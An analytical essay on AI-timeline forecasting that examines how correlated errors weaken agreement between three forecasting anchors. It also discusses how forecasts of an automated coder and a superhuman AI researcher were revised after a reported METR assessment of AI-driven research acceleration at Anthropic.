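For example, if the shared error has a standard deviation of two years and each method's own error has a standard deviation of one year, *ρ* is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8.

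Averaging several methods reduces only their own errors, so *n* correlated methods are only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones. Setting the variance of their average equal to *σ*²/*m*, the variance for *m* independent methods, and solving for *m* gives

effective number of methods = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.8, three methods count as 3/2.6, or 1.15.

| Correlation | Three methods count as | Ten methods count as | Most that any number can count as |
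|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

The last column is 1/*ρ*. With a correlation of 0.8, a forecaster could add a thousand more anchors of the same kind without reaching the equivalent of 1.3 independent methods. Adding one method with unrelated errors would raise the total from 1.15 to 2.15.

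Climate scientists can estimate how many independent models a group of models is equivalent to by comparing the models' results with the climate of the past century. In 2011, Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler found that 24 climate models were equivalent to only about eight independent ones. No comparable historical record exists for forecasts of the automated coder, so forecasters have to judge the correlation between methods from what the methods have in common.

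### What the three methods have in common

All three methods use the same simulation to turn a capability level into a date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the anchors put the automated coder at 180, 185 and 190 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Starting from 161 points in August 2026 and growing by 15 points a year, the index reaches these levels in November 2027, March 2028 and July 2028. If it grows by only 10 points a year, it reaches them in July 2028, January 2029 and July 2029. Forecasts that assumed 15 points a year would then be eight months to a year too early under every method, and comparing the methods would not reveal the error.

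The trends behind the anchors also have a common cause. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's computing power and the time horizon of its models had grown at nearly the same rate, and they argue that growth in compute drives growth in time horizon. Compute probably affects the other two anchors too, because better models help engineers more, and a company with more chips can serve more customers and use the revenue to buy more chips.

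The following dates come from the simple formulas for each anchor, not from the full model. The last column assumes that a slowdown in compute halves the growth rate of every anchor from August 2026.

| Anchor | Inputs | Steady growth | Growth halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift | 2x to 20x, with uplift minus one doubling every 5 months | May 2028 | February 2030 |
| Time horizon | One work-year at 80% reliability, doubling every 4 months | September 2029 | October 2032 |
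| Revenue | $60 billion to an invented $600 billion, growing 6x a year | November 2027 | March 2029 |

One change makes all three dates between 16 and 37 months later. Three steady trends might not be three separate reasons to expect steady progress, because companies adding chips at a steady rate could explain them all. Hiring more researchers might not make up for a slowdown in compute growth, because Whitfill and colleagues think staff growth could plausibly slow along with it. The AI Futures Model allows for slower growth in both, but in the same way for every anchor.

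Much of the data comes from one company, Anthropic. Kokotajlo started his estimate of how fast uplift is growing from Anthropic's surveys of its own staff. Anthropic's sales account for most of the recent acceleration in revenue. Kokotajlo lowered his time-horizon threshold because of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. Even the correction for Mythos Preview being unusually far ahead relies on Anthropic's long-term trend.

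A shared cause can make agreement useful, as when three thermometers all respond to the temperature. If AI is getting closer to replacing engineers, task lengths, staff surveys and sales should all show it. But all three will also respond to some things that have little to do with how far away the automated coder is. For example, a burst of reinforcement learning spending that companies can't repeat would lengthen the tasks AI can do, speed up engineers and increase sales. A forecaster would then extrapolate all three trends too steeply.

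The comparison with *AI 2027* adds little as an independent check. Its simple form doesn't need the simulation, but Kokotajlo helped write the scenario, and the scenario's timetable drew on METR's time-horizon trend. The grade for how fast events are moving also includes uplift, time horizon and revenue, so it partly averages the same three trends again.

### How a threshold can contain the answer

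The forecaster may be the most important thing the methods have in common. Kokotajlo chose the inputs for every anchor in his forecast, and the data leave a lot of room for judgement, especially about the thresholds.

Nobody has data on what the leading company earns when it first has an automated coder, so a forecaster has to choose the revenue threshold by imagining the company at that time. A forecaster who expects the milestone in January 2028 will tend to imagine the company's revenue on that date, which will be about $760 billion if it grows 6x a year from $60 billion. The forecaster then enters roughly that figure as the threshold, and the method gives January 2028.

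Another forecaster might expect the automated coder in January 2030 and revenue growth of only 3.5x a year. They would imagine a company with revenue of about $4.3 trillion, and the method would give that same date. Both forecasters would take the revenue result as confirmation of what they already believed, though neither had looked at a result beforehand or been dishonest.

The time-horizon threshold leaves even more room for judgement, since forecasters have proposed values from six weeks to more than a century. Kokotajlo's date depends much less on the uplift threshold, but it depends heavily on the doubling time, which he also estimated partly by judgement. If a forecaster chose the revenue and time-horizon thresholds to match the uplift date, the agreement would not be evidence for that date.

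In a footnote to the AI Futures Project's post, the forecasters acknowledge that they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when they chose their inputs. They did their best not to look at the results before choosing, but Lifland had already seen the results of the simplified uplift model when he set his own inputs for uplift. Lifland's having seen those results doesn't affect Kokotajlo's forecast, since Kokotajlo chose his own inputs.

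Not looking at the results helps keep a forecaster from adjusting the inputs until the dates match, but the circularity in the revenue example can arise even if the forecaster never sees a result. Kokotajlo must also have known roughly where one of the three dates would fall, because the group had published forecasts from the time-horizon version of its model since December 2025.

A better test would have a different person choose the inputs for each anchor, without seeing the others' inputs or any of the resulting dates. The forecasts would still depend on the same simulation, but one person's expectations could no longer bring all three dates closer together.

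### Agreement that is too close

Kokotajlo's dates may be closer together than independent methods would normally produce. His forecast from uplift alone had an 80% interval 54 months wide, which implies a standard deviation of about 21 months if the distribution is bell-shaped. If the other two methods are about as uncertain, how often should all three medians fall within seven months of each other?

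| Correlation between errors | Chance that three dates fall within seven months |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 14% |
| 0.95 | 46% |

Such close agreement is about 15 times as likely with a correlation of 0.95 as with none. So it is evidence *against* independence, if the methods are as uncertain as their intervals imply.

The methods could instead be more accurate than that. If each method's error had a standard deviation of only six months, independent methods would agree this closely about 31% of the time. But it is hard to believe that anyone can date the automated coder to within six months using thresholds nobody has measured. Kokotajlo doesn't seem to believe it either, since his final 80% interval is 39 months wide. Shared error is the more likely explanation for the agreement, because the methods have so much in common.

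Close agreement also matters less than it seems to, even when the methods are independent. Averaging three independent forecasts, each with a standard deviation of 21 months, gives a standard deviation of 12 months. If the forecaster is sure of the three standard deviations, the average has the same standard deviation whether the dates are a week apart or two years apart. The distance between the dates becomes informative when the forecaster is unsure how large the errors are. Even then, it reflects only the errors that differ between methods, because a shared error moves all the dates equally.

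### Weighing agreement with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which agreement should change a forecaster's confidence:

odds after agreement = odds before × (chance of agreement if the forecast is right / chance of agreement if it is wrong)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster starts with even odds that a forecast is right, which could mean, for instance, within a year of the true date. The methods have a 0.6 chance of agreeing if the forecast is right. If they are independent, they might have only a 0.05 chance of agreeing on a wrong date. Agreement then multiplies the odds by 12, raising the probability that the forecast is right from 50% to 92%. If shared errors raise the chance of agreeing on a wrong date to 0.5, agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and the probability rises to 55%.

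The second figure can hold even if the methods share only some of their errors. Suppose some wrong forecasts come from a shared error, and the methods then agree as often as when they are right, while the rest come from separate errors, and the methods then agree 5% of the time.

| Wrong forecasts due to a shared error | Chance of agreement if wrong | Probability of being right after agreement |
|---|---|---|
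| None | 5% | 92% |
| 20% | 16% | 79% |
| 50% | 33% | 65% |
| 80% | 49% | 55% |
| All | 60% | 50% |

Even a modest chance of shared error therefore removes much of the benefit. The forecaster needs to judge which errors are most likely to make the predicted date wrong. A slowdown in compute or a few unexpectedly hard final coding tasks would affect every anchor. An unrepresentative set of METR tasks and a temporary rise in AI prices would each affect mostly one anchor. The shared errors seem more likely to cause a miss of several years, so the lower rows are probably closer to the truth.

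### Robust results in biology and climate science

*The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) recommends studying a problem with several models that share a central biological assumption but simplify the problem in different ways. Levins calls a result robust if the models all give similar results, because it then doesn't depend on the details of any one simplification.

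One of Levins's examples was the idea that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. Two quite different models supported it, one with two types of environment and the other with a continuous range. But both assumed that evolution moves towards the best possible outcome, and both ignored genetics. He therefore added a third model that included a gene with two variants, and it supported the same conclusion.

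He also gave an example of agreement that misled. A standard equation for population growth is

d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(*K* − *x*)/*K*

where *x* is the size of the population, *r* is its natural growth rate and *K* is the size the environment can support. This equation implies that fast-growing species have smaller populations on average. A very different model, with many predators and prey and no *K*, gave the same result. But Levins traced both results to the same quirk. A high *r* also made populations crash faster when they got too large, which biologists had never meant *r* to represent.

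The result reversed when he subtracted a term *px* for deaths from outside predators. The population then settles at *K*(1 − *p*/*r*). With *K* at 1,000 and *p* at 0.1, raising the growth rate *r* from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the population from 500 to 800.

The agreement between the anchors could be evidence, or it could come from an assumption they share. To find out, the forecasters would need a method that drops an assumption the others have in common, as Levins's genetic model did. The closest existing candidate is Kwa's simplified model, because someone outside the group chose its inputs. Its 2032 forecast is for 99% automation of AI research and development, a more demanding milestone than the automated coder. However, it uses the same equation for software progress as the AI Futures Model.

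Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticised Levins's method in 1993, concluding that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition" (quoted in Bycroft 2010, *Going Outside the Model*). They accepted that if at least one of the models is true, anything that all of them imply must be true. But if every model is false, their agreement does not guarantee that their shared conclusion is true, and it may only reflect the way people build models.

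All three anchor methods are simplifications, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. But a forecasting method can give roughly the right date without being true in every detail. If at least one of the three is probably within a few months of the truth, and all three agree, then the date is probably about right. This argument is valid, but it needs a separate reason to trust at least one of the methods that much. None of them has predicted an automated coder before, and using their agreement as the reason would be circular.

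The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed that repeated evidence can be better than varied evidence, which scientists usually prefer. In their model, an instrument is either reliable or gives random readings. Suppose a hypothesis starts at even odds, each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive reading 20% of the time. Positive readings from two separate instruments raise the probability of the hypothesis to 84%, while two positive readings from the same instrument raise it to 88%. An unreliable instrument would rarely give two positive readings, so the second one suggests that the instrument is reliable.

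This doesn't help a forecaster who runs three anchors through one simulation, because a faulty simulation doesn't give random results. If an unreliable instrument always repeats its first reading, a second positive reading leaves the probability at the 69% it reached after the first.

Climate science is a closer comparison because its models also project an uncertain future. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), Parker considered whether agreement between the models of the time made a hypothesis about future climate likely to be true, justified significantly more confidence in it, or made the evidence for it more secure. Parker found that the arguments examined established none of these. This conclusion covers only what agreement adds, so the models could still be right and scientists could have other reasons to trust them.

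Forecasters of the automated coder are in a weaker position than climate scientists. Climate models use established physics, many separate teams build them, and scientists can test them against long records of observations. If agreement between models adds little evidence even in climate science, it should add less when a few colleagues run one simulation with inputs they guessed.

Dethier argues in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling* that this failure doesn't come from the models. On this view, agreement is a reliable sign of support only when the competing hypotheses exclude each other. Forecast dates meet that condition, because the automated coder can't first arrive in both 2028 and 2040. Agreement is therefore more suitable as evidence for a date than for many questions in climate science. But methods with a shared error could still agree on 2028 when the true date is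 2040, so the forecaster has to estimate how likely that is.

### The same methods with different forecasters

The forecast date seems to depend much more on who chooses the inputs than on which anchoring method they use. Kokotajlo's three methods gave dates within months of each other, but the final medians of Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland, who used the same three methods, range from November 2027 to January 2030.

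These figures allow a rough estimate of the correlation. The three forecasters' medians have a standard deviation of about 13 months. Suppose that the dates from Kokotajlo's three methods have a standard deviation of four months. If a forecaster's general outlook moves all of that person's dates together, the correlation between the methods is

*ρ* = 13² / (13² + 4²) ≈ 0.91

Kokotajlo's three methods would then count as only 1.06 independent ones.

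This estimate is crude because there are only three forecasters and their final medians include manual adjustments. If those adjustments account for half of the standard deviation between forecasters, the correlation falls to 0.73 and the effective number rises to 1.22. But the calculation leaves out any errors that all three forecasters share, including errors in the simulation, and adding those would lower the effective number.

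The agreement between Kokotajlo's methods isn't a reason to think he has better judgement than the other two. If Lifland's three methods also agree with one another, on a later date, the same argument would make Lifland more confident in his own forecast, and the two forecasts can't both be right. Kokotajlo could still have better judgement, in which case his date might be right despite their disagreement.

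Sarma and colleagues found the same pattern across the field, where people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. A reader of the August post pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for top-expert-dominating AI had not converged as the predicted dates approached. Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning".

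Kokotajlo's small change is still defensible. If the correlation between the methods is 0.8, combining three of them should reduce the standard deviation by about 7%, which would shorten a 54-month interval to about 50 months. Treating the methods as independent would shorten it to 31 months.

### What agreement and disagreement can reveal

Agreement between the methods shows that Kokotajlo's guesses about the three anchors are reasonably consistent with each other. They might not have been, since people can easily hold beliefs about task length, engineers' speed and company revenue that imply very different dates.

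The simple formulas show that the dates could easily have differed. With steady exponential growth, the 80% time horizon reaches one work-year 16 months after uplift reaches Kokotajlo's threshold. That gap shrinks to two months if each doubling of the time horizon takes 0.92 times as long as the one before, and grows to 44 months if each takes 1.1 times as long.

Agreement between these two anchors therefore depends partly on whether the doublings get easier, which is one of the most disputed questions about time horizon. Someone who trusts the uplift forecast and the one-year threshold could take this as a reason to think the doublings do get easier. But steady doublings with a much shorter threshold would also give the same date as the uplift forecast, May 2028, when the time horizon would be about 130 hours, or three working weeks.

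Agreement also makes the forecast depend less on any single anchor. If METR found a serious flaw in its tasks, or if a price war made revenue useless as a guide, Kokotajlo could drop the affected anchor without moving his median much. But a mistake in the simulation or a wrong estimate of how much AI speeds up research would still affect the dates from every anchor.

Disagreement would have been more useful in one respect. If uplift had given 2028 and time horizon 2045, at least one would have been far from the truth, whatever errors they shared. The forecasters would have known to look for a bad threshold or a wrong growth rate, and the mixture would have been wider. Kwa had already used the anchors this way when he argued that the uplift evidence made time-horizon forecasts as late as 2049 look unlikely.

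## How the forecasts fared against later evidence

The first serious test of the August forecasts came on 5 November 2026, when METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its AI. AI's contribution to that progress was much larger than the AI Futures Model had predicted. The forecasters had changed their dates several times before, but much of that came from changes to their models.

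### Revisions from April 2025 to November 2026

Lifland's forecasts show the pattern, though the milestone changed along the way:

| Date | Milestone | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 (his models gave 2027 and 2028) | First forecast |
| After June 2025 | Superhuman coder, time horizon model only | November 2029, previously August 2027 | Corrected errors |
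| December 2025 | Superhuman coder, model output only | Up to five years later than before | New model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | New model, data and judgement |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2030 | New anchors, corrections and a clearer definition |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | METR's assessment |

The two big moves towards later dates in the forecasts came from correcting the time horizon model and then replacing it, and had little to do with news about AI.

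The causes of the 2026 revisions are harder to separate. Kokotajlo's shorter doubling time came partly from METR's new set of tasks, which gave different results for the same AI models. By August the group had also added two anchors, corrected the simulation and begun to assume that nobody would deliberately slow AI down. Any of these could explain why Lifland's median moved earlier by about half a year.

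The November revision is easier to attribute to new data. Lifland and colleagues kept the August model and its parameter distributions, and worked out what they implied if METR was right. All the forecasters then expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo's August median for that milestone had been December 2028. Lifland's August median for the automated coder had been January 2030, so his median for the superhuman AI researcher must have been later than that, and it moved earlier by at least two years.

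An automated coder should arrive before a superhuman AI researcher, so the forecasters' medians for it should now be no later than 2027. That is a big change for Lifland and Halstead, but not necessarily for Kokotajlo, whose August median was already November 2027.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had far more access than outside evaluators usually get. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

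The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers some models the company hasn't released. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace. If the index is linear in the logarithm of effective compute, as the AI Futures Model assumes, effective compute that used to grow tenfold a year would now grow about 80-fold a year.

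Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its growth since then look faster than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. *Over eight months of progress in two* had raised the opposite possibility in the spring, that Anthropic tunes its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks than for Epoch AI's.

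The result depends heavily on the unreleased models, which make it much harder to argue that there was one jump, at Mythos Preview, and no lasting change of pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone who looks only at public models can make that argument.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial speedup in late 2025.

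Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

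Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In August the company had said in a public document that the speedup from AI was significant but still less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the claim was more tentative in the private version of the document, and that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of its indicators. The agreement supports METR's figure only slightly, because both estimates rely on Anthropic's data.

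METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers told METR that they were seeing "signs of life". Anthropic did not have a superhuman AI researcher in October 2026, whatever the acceleration implies about 2027.

### Why the August model gave this a low probability

Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's figures that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Crediting AI with 80% of the 0.9 gain over the old pace gives about the same result, 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

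To speed up overall progress 1.7-fold, AI has to help researchers by far more than that. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, using a doubling of the overall pace as the example.

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress must more than double for overall progress to double, because software has to supply all of the acceleration. In Kwa's simplified model, where compute grows 2.6-fold a year and software 5-fold, software progress must be 2.6 times as fast. Cotra used a range of two to three times.

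Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, software progress rises only with the square root of labour, so labour must be four to nine times as fast to make progress two to three times as fast.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months, researchers would need an uplift of about 10x, as if they had ten days for every day that passed outside the company. She stresses that the figure is very uncertain.

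Kokotajlo's August inputs were nowhere near that. His coding uplift of 2x, with uplift minus one doubling every five months, would have reached 2.5x by November. To see what this implies for overall progress, suppose that researchers spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. By the Cobb-Douglas formula, research labour then speeds up by the square root of 2.5, or 1.6x. Greenblatt has a formula for the next step, which Tadepalli (2026) uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*:

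software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

This turns the 1.6x into a speedup of 1.3x in software progress and about 1.2x in overall progress. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

Running the calculation backwards shows what METR's figures would imply for the uplift anchor. The last column keeps Kokotajlo's 20x threshold and five-month doubling time, and counts from November 2026.

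| Overall speedup from AI | Where it comes from | Research labour | Coding | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.18x | Kokotajlo's August inputs | 1.6x | 2.5x | May 2028 |
| 1.32x | METR's 1.4x for all developers, 80% due to AI | 2.1x | 4.5x | November 2027 |
| 1.45x | METR's 1.9x, half due to AI | 2.7x | 7.1x | July 2027 |
| 1.7x | Lifland and colleagues' estimate | 3.9x | 15x | January 2027 |

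On these assumptions, an AI-driven speedup of 1.7x would mean that coding was already close to the threshold. But the table leaves out diminishing returns. With those included, Cotra's labour uplift of 10x would require a coding uplift of 100x, which is well beyond the threshold and hard to believe. Either AI already helps a lot with research tasks other than coding, or the labour uplift is lower than 10x and something besides AI explains more of the acceleration.

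### What the result tests

METR's result bears on one of the simulation's intermediate predictions, how much AI would be speeding up overall progress in November 2026. METR did not run anything like the firing test, so the August forecasts for the date of the automated coder could all still turn out to be right.

The forecasts from all three anchors use that simulation, so their agreement in August could not have revealed an error in it. The error seems to have made all three dates too late.

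How much too late the forecast is depends on what went wrong. If AI is closer to replacing coders than the anchors implied, the forecast date moves earlier directly. If the model was right about coding but underestimated how much research gets done with a given amount of AI help, AI is no closer to the threshold today than the model implied, but it will progress toward it faster. If METR's estimate is too high, the forecast may not be too late at all.

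Lifland and colleagues examined both the model's parameter values and its structure to find out why the old dates had been wrong. One of their leading candidate explanations concerns coding at a level close to that of an automated coder. They called the analysis highly preliminary, reached no strong conclusions, and published new dates before they knew the cause.

### Filtering the simulated histories

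The group's main new forecast reuses the August simulation. The forecasters kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate of the AI-driven speedup. In those runs, the median date for reaching a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027.

Runs that reach a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 are usually accelerating very fast by then. When the forecasters also required a 1.2x speedup in May 2026, the forecast dates became later, because rising from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months is slower growth than is typical of those runs.

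Filtering is a sensible way to update a model when its runs include the right history. It is riskier here because the model gave the observation a probability below 4%. Fewer than 400 of every 10,000 runs remain, and they may have unusual parameters that reproduce the speedup for the wrong reason. For instance, if Anthropic's progress came partly from extra experiment compute, filtering would pick runs in which AI produced that part of the progress instead.

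In the median surviving run, AI already matched a median researcher's research taste in September 2026. The P-Zero results that Halstead cited in August support this for tasks with checkable answers. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its researchers considered none of the designs useful, which is hard to reconcile with that level of taste.

Conditioning on 1.7x also treats METR's estimate as true, though someone who believed the August model should have had some doubts about the estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 4% chance to a speedup of at least 1.7x, and that METR would report such a speedup 60% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, METR's report raises the 4% to only 20%. A forecaster who started at 30% would reach 72%. The group's large revision is easier to justify if the forecasters trusted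 METR much more than that, or had never trusted their own 4%.

### A second cluster of dates

Lifland and colleagues compared the filtered model with several simpler methods. These are the resulting dates for a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 | METR's estimate and the August simulation |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 | The recent pace of AI progress |
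| Research uplift per index point | July or December 2027 | How much more each extra point on the capabilities index now speeds up software research |
| Automation levels | Late 2027 | Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | During 2027 | Feedback from AI research to better AI |
| Labour uplift | Mid-2028 | Staff's estimates of their own speedup, extended exponentially |

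The straight-line method assumes no further acceleration, so by itself it doesn't depend on AI continuing to speed up research. It gives September instead of July, or July instead of September, depending on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty in its parameters.

The automation method's forecast depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. That share would reach 100% in early 2028 if it kept rising by about 25 percentage points every six months, but would pass 95% in spring 2027 if it followed an S-shaped curve. Both projections measure the share of work that AI leads under human supervision, as rated by Anthropic's own models, whereas a superhuman AI researcher would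 have to work without humans.

This cluster is more independent than the one in August in that it depends less on the simulation. Staff surveys and automation levels produce dates without using it, so a single mistake in the simulation can't move every result. But the research taste method is less separate than it looks, because it is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and the forecasters used the filtered runs to judge which of its parameters were plausible.

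In another way, the new cluster is *less* independent. The August anchors already relied heavily on Anthropic, but METR's time horizon trend at least covered several companies over several years. Almost everything in the November table comes from Anthropic's past year. If that year was unusual, the index, the staff's estimates and the share of work done by AI could all be off in the same direction.

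Davidson's model adds little evidence of its own because its date is conditional on a software-only singularity, and whether one would happen is one of the main things in dispute. In that scenario, AI improves software fast enough for progress to keep accelerating without more chips.

The forecasters also chose and published these methods within five days of METR's report, when they already knew roughly what it implied. They acknowledged that they were hurrying and might have made modelling errors. The predicted dates span about 16 months, so they don't agree as suspiciously closely as Kokotajlo's three anchors do. But the six methods draw mainly on METR's index estimate and Anthropic's reports about its own work, so they amount to closer to two pieces of evidence than six.

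### Did experiment compute cause the acceleration?

Karthik Tadepalli, who writes the blog Beyond Imitation, at first largely agreed with METR but later argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that people were updating too quickly. The main objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute but not in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments.

A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips, since they can test more ideas. If experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast under Greenblatt's model, even without additional help from AI. After allowing for this, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration. In the uplift table above, lowering AI's share from 80% to 50% moves the forecast for the automated coder from January to July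 2027.

AI is arguably still the cause if Anthropic bought or reassigned chips because AI had made its researchers faster. Even if that explains the past, the role of chips matters for the forecast, because a company can raise the share of its chips that run experiments only so far. Data on how Anthropic has divided its compute over time could settle much of this question, and compute allocation is one of the measures Anthropic proposes that AI developers publish.

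### How much faster are the researchers?

Tadepalli also doubts that AI helps Anthropic's researchers as much as they say. METR described informal Slack polls in which employees picked an emoji to show how many times faster the newest model made them, and the reported uplift reached 12x in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra noted that 12x was close to the 10x she had calculated, but both numbers are too uncertain for the match to strongly support either.

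Tadepalli tested a more modest speedup of 7x by asking what Anthropic would give up to keep its AI. In Greenblatt's formula, speeding up labour 7-fold is worth as much as multiplying experiment compute by 7^(0.55/0.45), or about 11, so Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute to losing its AI. If the speedup from extra researchers grows only as the square root of their number, a 7x speedup is worth as much as having 49 times as many researchers. Anthropic should then prefer firing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both conclusions.

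OpenAI put this kind of question to its own staff. The median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. The same formulas turn the two answers into nearly the same labour uplift:

from compute: 0.7^(−0.45/0.55) ≈ 1.34

from headcount: (1/0.6)^0.5 ≈ 1.29

An uplift of about 1.3x would speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%, far less than the 70% that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. Asking people about trade-offs may be better than asking how many times faster they are, since it makes them think about what the help is worth. But the survey compared new models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so it leaves out any help researchers already got from GPT-5.2. Tadepalli also expects the true uplift to be a little higher than 1.3x.

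These two surveys come from different companies, and Anthropic's AI could be helping its researchers more than OpenAI's does, but the gap between 1.3x and 12x is too large for that to be the whole explanation. Until one company asks both questions about the same models, the uplift anchor's current value will be almost as uncertain as it was in August.

### One jump or continuing acceleration?

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer's ongoing thread of short comments, offers a different explanation. The industry-wide growth rate of the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in 2024, around the time companies introduced reasoning models, and most of that increase came from OpenAI. Anthropic's growth rate did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company's growth rate therefore doubled only once, at different times.

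Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents in 2024 were too weak. Instead, nostalgebraist attributes it to the large-scale use of reinforcement learning to train reasoning, and asks why Anthropic's acceleration a year later shouldn't have the same cause. Both companies' scores seem to have risen in a roughly straight line after the change, though the data are sparse and noisy.

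If Anthropic's pace doubled once and then held steady, it would make as much progress each year as it used to make in two. If AI is causing the acceleration, better AI should raise the pace again. The straight-line research taste method gives 2027 even without a further rise, but the filtered model's February date requires the pace to rise again.

METR's view of how the acceleration began is close to nostalgebraist's, since METR also thinks factors other than AI played a part in late 2025. They disagree about what is sustaining the pace now. METR credits AI, but its reasons are redacted, so readers have to weigh nostalgebraist's simple explanation, which fits the public data, against the judgement of people who saw much more information.

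Google DeepMind's experience partly supports the sceptics. In October it reported no significant speedup in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

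Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind has largely closed the public gap with Anthropic and OpenAI, although most observers thought its internal AI was weaker. If AI's help were decisive, the companies with the best internal models should have pulled further ahead.

The lab's chief, however, later called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains, in an interview published on 29 November (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements can be true, because a company needs more research effort to keep progress steady as ideas get harder to find, and AI may be supplying that effort. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements. A steady index is compatible with AI contributing to progress, but the chief's remark doesn't show that progress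 at Google DeepMind has accelerated as it has at Anthropic.

### Lower odds for 2027

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts most of METR's picture but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

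He thinks people should have made many of the November corrections months earlier. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x about six weeks before METR's report. On this view, a large revision is a sign that the earlier forecast was wrong, and the exact points on Anthropic's index shouldn't have mattered so much.

Tadepalli disagrees with the group most about what comes after automated research. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Tadepalli objects that METR studied only how AI speeds up AI research. People with later forecasts often expect a bottleneck after that, such as collecting data in fields where results are hard to check, and they can't learn from METR's report whether they are wrong.

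That objection has little bearing on the automated coder, which comes before the disputed stage. The arguments about experiment compute and labour uplift are more relevant to it, and they concern the speed of progress more than its direction.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Many forecasters have underestimated AI in recent years. Bio Anchors forecast transformative AI around 2050, largely because its assumed rate of algorithmic progress was too low. In April 2026, Redwood Research's Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI was making Anthropic's staff four times as fast, and his forecast for overall acceleration in 2026 now looks low. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic. If Anthropic met its 2025 revenue target, it exceeded its highest target for the end of 2026 about nine months early.

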